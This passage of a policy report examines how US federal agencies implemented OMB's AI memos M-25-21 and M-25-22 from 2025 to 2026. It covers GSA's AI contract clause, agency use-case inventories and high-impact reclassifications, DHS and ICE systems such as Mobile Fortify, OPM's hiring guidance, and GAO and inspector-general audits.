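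In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause that went well beyond M-25-22. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have turned the memo's preference for American AI into a ban on foreign AI, including components that non-US entities had developed or controlled. It would have given the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA also asked for documentation consistent with NIST's framework.

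Contractors objected to the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to law firm Jenner & Block's alert *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. In June, GSA limited the clause to large language models. It also withdrew the broad license and added protections for trade secrets and vendors' existing intellectual property, as law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

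The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and a move toward risk-based screening of foreign ownership, but still wanted a clearer scope, narrower government ownership of data and intellectual property, and a phased start. It also thought some of the obligations on developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, were unworkable. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about the revised draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". All of these comments addressed GSA's clause, not M-25-22 itself.

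GSA announced the final clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. That includes document and productivity tools, some of which M-25-22 might exempt as common commercial products. Contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours.

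*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes outputs markedly more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. M-25-22 had only suggested that agencies consider requiring notice of new features. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time.

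GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government can use. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. An agency that buys AI outside GSA's contracts still has to negotiate its own terms under M-25-22 and M-26-04.

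## Reception and compliance, April 2025 to December 2026

The White House presented M-25-21 as cutting bureaucracy, but the first outside readers mainly noticed how much of Biden's policy it kept. Brookings, a Washington think tank, concluded in May 2025 that OMB had reinforced Biden's arrangements instead of dismantling them. It expected the staff, review procedures and inventories agencies had already built to stay useful, and said implementation was the thing to watch.

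Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology policy, was warier. In FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* (2025), he called it "encouraging" that the memo still made agencies address AI's risks. But he doubted that all agencies would follow it, and singled out the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Trump had set up to cut federal spending and staff. OMB did not immediately answer FedScoop's question about how the memos would apply to DOGE.

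By March 2026, Langevin was also worried about the text of M-25-21. She argued that because the memo leaves so much to each agency, the protection a person gets may depend on the agency's budget and technical staff rather than on how risky its AI is. Much of the later criticism from civil-liberties groups concerned particular agencies and systems.

### Compliance plans

Most agencies published their AI strategies and compliance plans in September and October 2025. Langevin compared four agencies and found very different levels of preparation:

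- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems. A waiver needed a written risk assessment of the particular system.
- GSA had a team that reviewed potential high-impact uses, and sent waiver requests to a board of senior officials as well as to the CAIO.
- The Labor Department had a form for assigning each use a risk category, and expected to grant no waivers.
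- The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., also expected no waivers, but was still writing its procedures.

Langevin counted DHS among the better-prepared agencies. Despite its good plan, DHS missed the April 2026 deadline for publishing its safeguards by about three months.

### The 2025 inventories

Agencies were supposed to publish their 2025 inventories by December 2, but OMB moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown. DHS published on the new date. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its inventory on February 10, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). GSA also published later than many other agencies.

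OMB's combined list, released on April 14, had 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilots. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a 105% increase from 2024, but it used the incomplete December 2024 count of 1,757. The increase from the final 2024 count of 2,133 was just under 70%, as in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

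Even that figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, and the agency told FedScoop that the cause was fuller reporting of research projects. Entries are also concentrated in five large agencies, which have supplied over half of them for three years, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

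About 12% of the 2025 entries were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. The number of these entries still rose, from 351 to around 430. Most of the 2025 high-impact entries were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where they made up 59% of the department's inventory.

Agencies listed another 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had determined were not. They often argued that the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for any decision. DHS alone put 46 active uses in this category in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool supplies only addresses, which officers check before acting. That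 argument is fair if the decision in question is whom to arrest, but weaker if it is which address to visit.

Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on M-24-10, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her criticism also applies to the Biden administration's M-24-10, which used the same phrase. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had already published criticism of DHS for interpreting the phrase narrowly under Biden.

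In its December 2025 AI strategy, HHS promised "comprehensive inventories" and "transparent risk-management practices." Its inventory then classified only two of nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, and neither was in full operation. A year earlier, HHS had placed four uses in the stricter categories. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that at least three of them were still in the inventory and that none was classified as high-impact.

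One HHS AI tool organizes data about children separated from their parents at the border. HHS determined that it only extracts facts from notices. Another, not yet deployed, would use generative AI to score scholarship essays from future nurses and other health workers as "the first cut". HHS did not list this second tool even as presumed high-impact, although an applicant could lose the scholarship because of a low score.

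Anex-Ries asked whether HHS was interpreting the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that outsiders can't check agencies' analysis unless it is published in full. Most of the ordinary entries are also brief, describing a system in a single sentence, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

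### The deadline of April 3, 2026

By April 3, agencies had to apply the minimum practices to each high-impact use of AI or stop using it. Soon afterward, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on a survey of 28 agencies, whose answers did not always match their inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
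| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Safeguard fields completed for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies; four other uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | It had complied, and had paused or stopped anything that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards | Monitoring plans unfinished; no completed independent review |
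| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information about appeals for the other two uses |
| EPA | It was still checking its uses | A records system reclassified as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still short of some requirements |
| Energy | No response | Two Microsoft AI assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reclassified as not high-impact |
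| GSA | It had not had to stop anything | No risk levels given |

VA had by far the most to document, and its inventory is the best evidence that a large agency could meet the deadline, though that evidence consists of VA's own answers on a form. Friedler noted that VA's 2025 entries in OMB's combined list gave less detail about protecting veterans than its 2024 entries. EPA's inventory shows the clearest breach. The agency reported that it was still using a high-impact system that did not meet all the requirements.

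The reclassifications are harder to judge. An office assistant that drafts emails probably isn't a principal basis for any important decision, so Energy may simply have corrected an earlier mistake. But reclassifying a tool also removes every required safeguard, and both Energy and EPA published their reclassifications around the deadline.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had excused a document-search tool from independent review. The department classified that tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Waivers are probably rare because it is easier for agencies to determine that a use isn't high-impact than to issue a waiver.

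The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor published an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

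DHS published its update in July. It is less clear what the other four have published since April. Before the deadline, components of the Justice Department had reported unfinished assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Later in the year, the FBI's top AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* page. Some of the gap could be uses that are new or too sensitive to publish.

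### Homeland Security's revisions

DHS has more than 50 high-impact AI uses, and in July it filled in most of the missing information about their safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the updated inventory with January's version and found that DHS had also changed the status of several systems.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity-checking app for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It did not give the justification that M-25-21 requires, and it deleted its earlier entries on safeguards. ICE moved its license plate tool back to pilot status, which exempts it from the minimum practices, and deleted its safeguard entries too. ICE did not explain how a tool in operational use since September 2025 had become a pilot.

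Other revisions made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact. ICE disclosed that it had been using a translation system in immigration interviews since June 2025, though it had previously listed the system as not yet deployed. ICE also retired two high-impact systems, one that scored job applicants' résumés and another, Hurricane Score, that had rated since 2019 how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. DHS did not say whether the April deadline influenced either retirement, so neither can be confidently credited to M-25-21.

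Anex-Ries wanted to know what safeguards had applied between April and July to the systems whose entries had been blank. DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

In September, DHS put a new internal AI directive into effect. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported that the directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance but lets the department's CAIO waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of CDT objected that a ban with "its own off switch" does not bind anyone. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the waiver power a loophole "big enough to drive a truck through".

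A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the CAIO still cannot excuse a system from M-25-21's minimum practices unless the waiver meets that memo's own test. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, and M-25-21 has no equivalent, so that memo would not prevent a waiver of the ban. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

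### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to CBP. CBP's systems compare them with government records and return possible matches and biographical information. A wrong match could contribute to detaining the wrong person. DHS accepts that the app is high-impact.

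ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app on May 20, 2025, about six weeks after OMB issued the memo. Eight months later, ICE's inventory entry for the app marked every safeguard as in progress: testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, a fail-safe, appeals and feedback. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts because it planned to do that during the assessment. It could use the app before completing these steps because the old safeguards had lapsed and the April 2026 deadline had not arrived.

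ICE also said that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the underlying models, which belong to CBP. ICE is still responsible for testing the app, which it could do by running known faces through it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups objected to ICE's Mobile Fortify app in November 2025. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. That assessment is separate from the AI impact assessment in M-25-21.

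By June 12, 2026, DHS had changed its answer on monitoring to state that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", as quoted in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The entry gave no monitoring results or error rate, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often the app misidentifies people.

DHS planned to give local police an ICE facial recognition app, according to a department document described by Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. M-25-21 does not bind local police, so any safeguards on their use of the app would depend largely on the conditions DHS sets.

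### AI in federal hiring

On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and reviewing files before an offer. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

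OPM acknowledged that M-25-21 presumes employment decisions to be high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) describes OPM's argument that AI output is usually not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the AI's work. In OPM's view, that review supplies "the decision's own justification". OPM did not claim that human involvement is enough by itself.

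Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the conclusion about evaluating applicants. Under it, an AI system could summarize, assess and recommend candidates and greatly affect who gets the job without being subject to any of the minimum practices. He stressed that labeling a tool high-impact doesn't prohibit its use, as OPM's memo also states.

OPM's argument is strongest when an official examines each case. Suppose a model ranks 500 applicants and a manager independently reviews the top 20 files. The ranking is the only evaluation the other 480 applicants receive, so it seems to be the basis for rejecting them. ICE's résumé-scoring tool, which ICE had classified as high-impact in January, raised the same issue.

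Careful review also takes staff. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring instead (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas was not discussing hiring, and an adviser at CBP took the opposite view at the same event. Still, if other offices are as short-staffed, officials may approve AI recommendations without the independent review that OPM's reasoning depends on.

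### Audits and other outside checks

Nearly everything known about compliance comes from the agencies themselves, and their past reporting has not always been reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were correctly characterized.

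DHS's inspector general also found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public inventory without formal justification, according to EconoTimes. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported separately on the inspector general's work and quoted a warning that weak governance increased the risk to Americans' safety and rights. These checks predate M-25-21 or concern earlier practice, so they are better evidence about the reliability of inventories than about the new memo.

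GAO returned to DHS in February 2026 and found that its January inventory contained the required information. GAO checked only that the information was there, with "in progress" counting as an answer, and did not check whether the systems worked. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the entries gave too little detail for the public to assess the risks of particular systems.

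GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that some officials had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate vendors' proposals, and that the agencies GAO spoke with did not regularly collect and share what they had learned. None of these audits tested whether a high-impact system's safeguards worked in practice.

M-25-21 was still in force in October 2026, when DHS's new directive followed the memo's provisions on sharing code and models. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance by April 2027.
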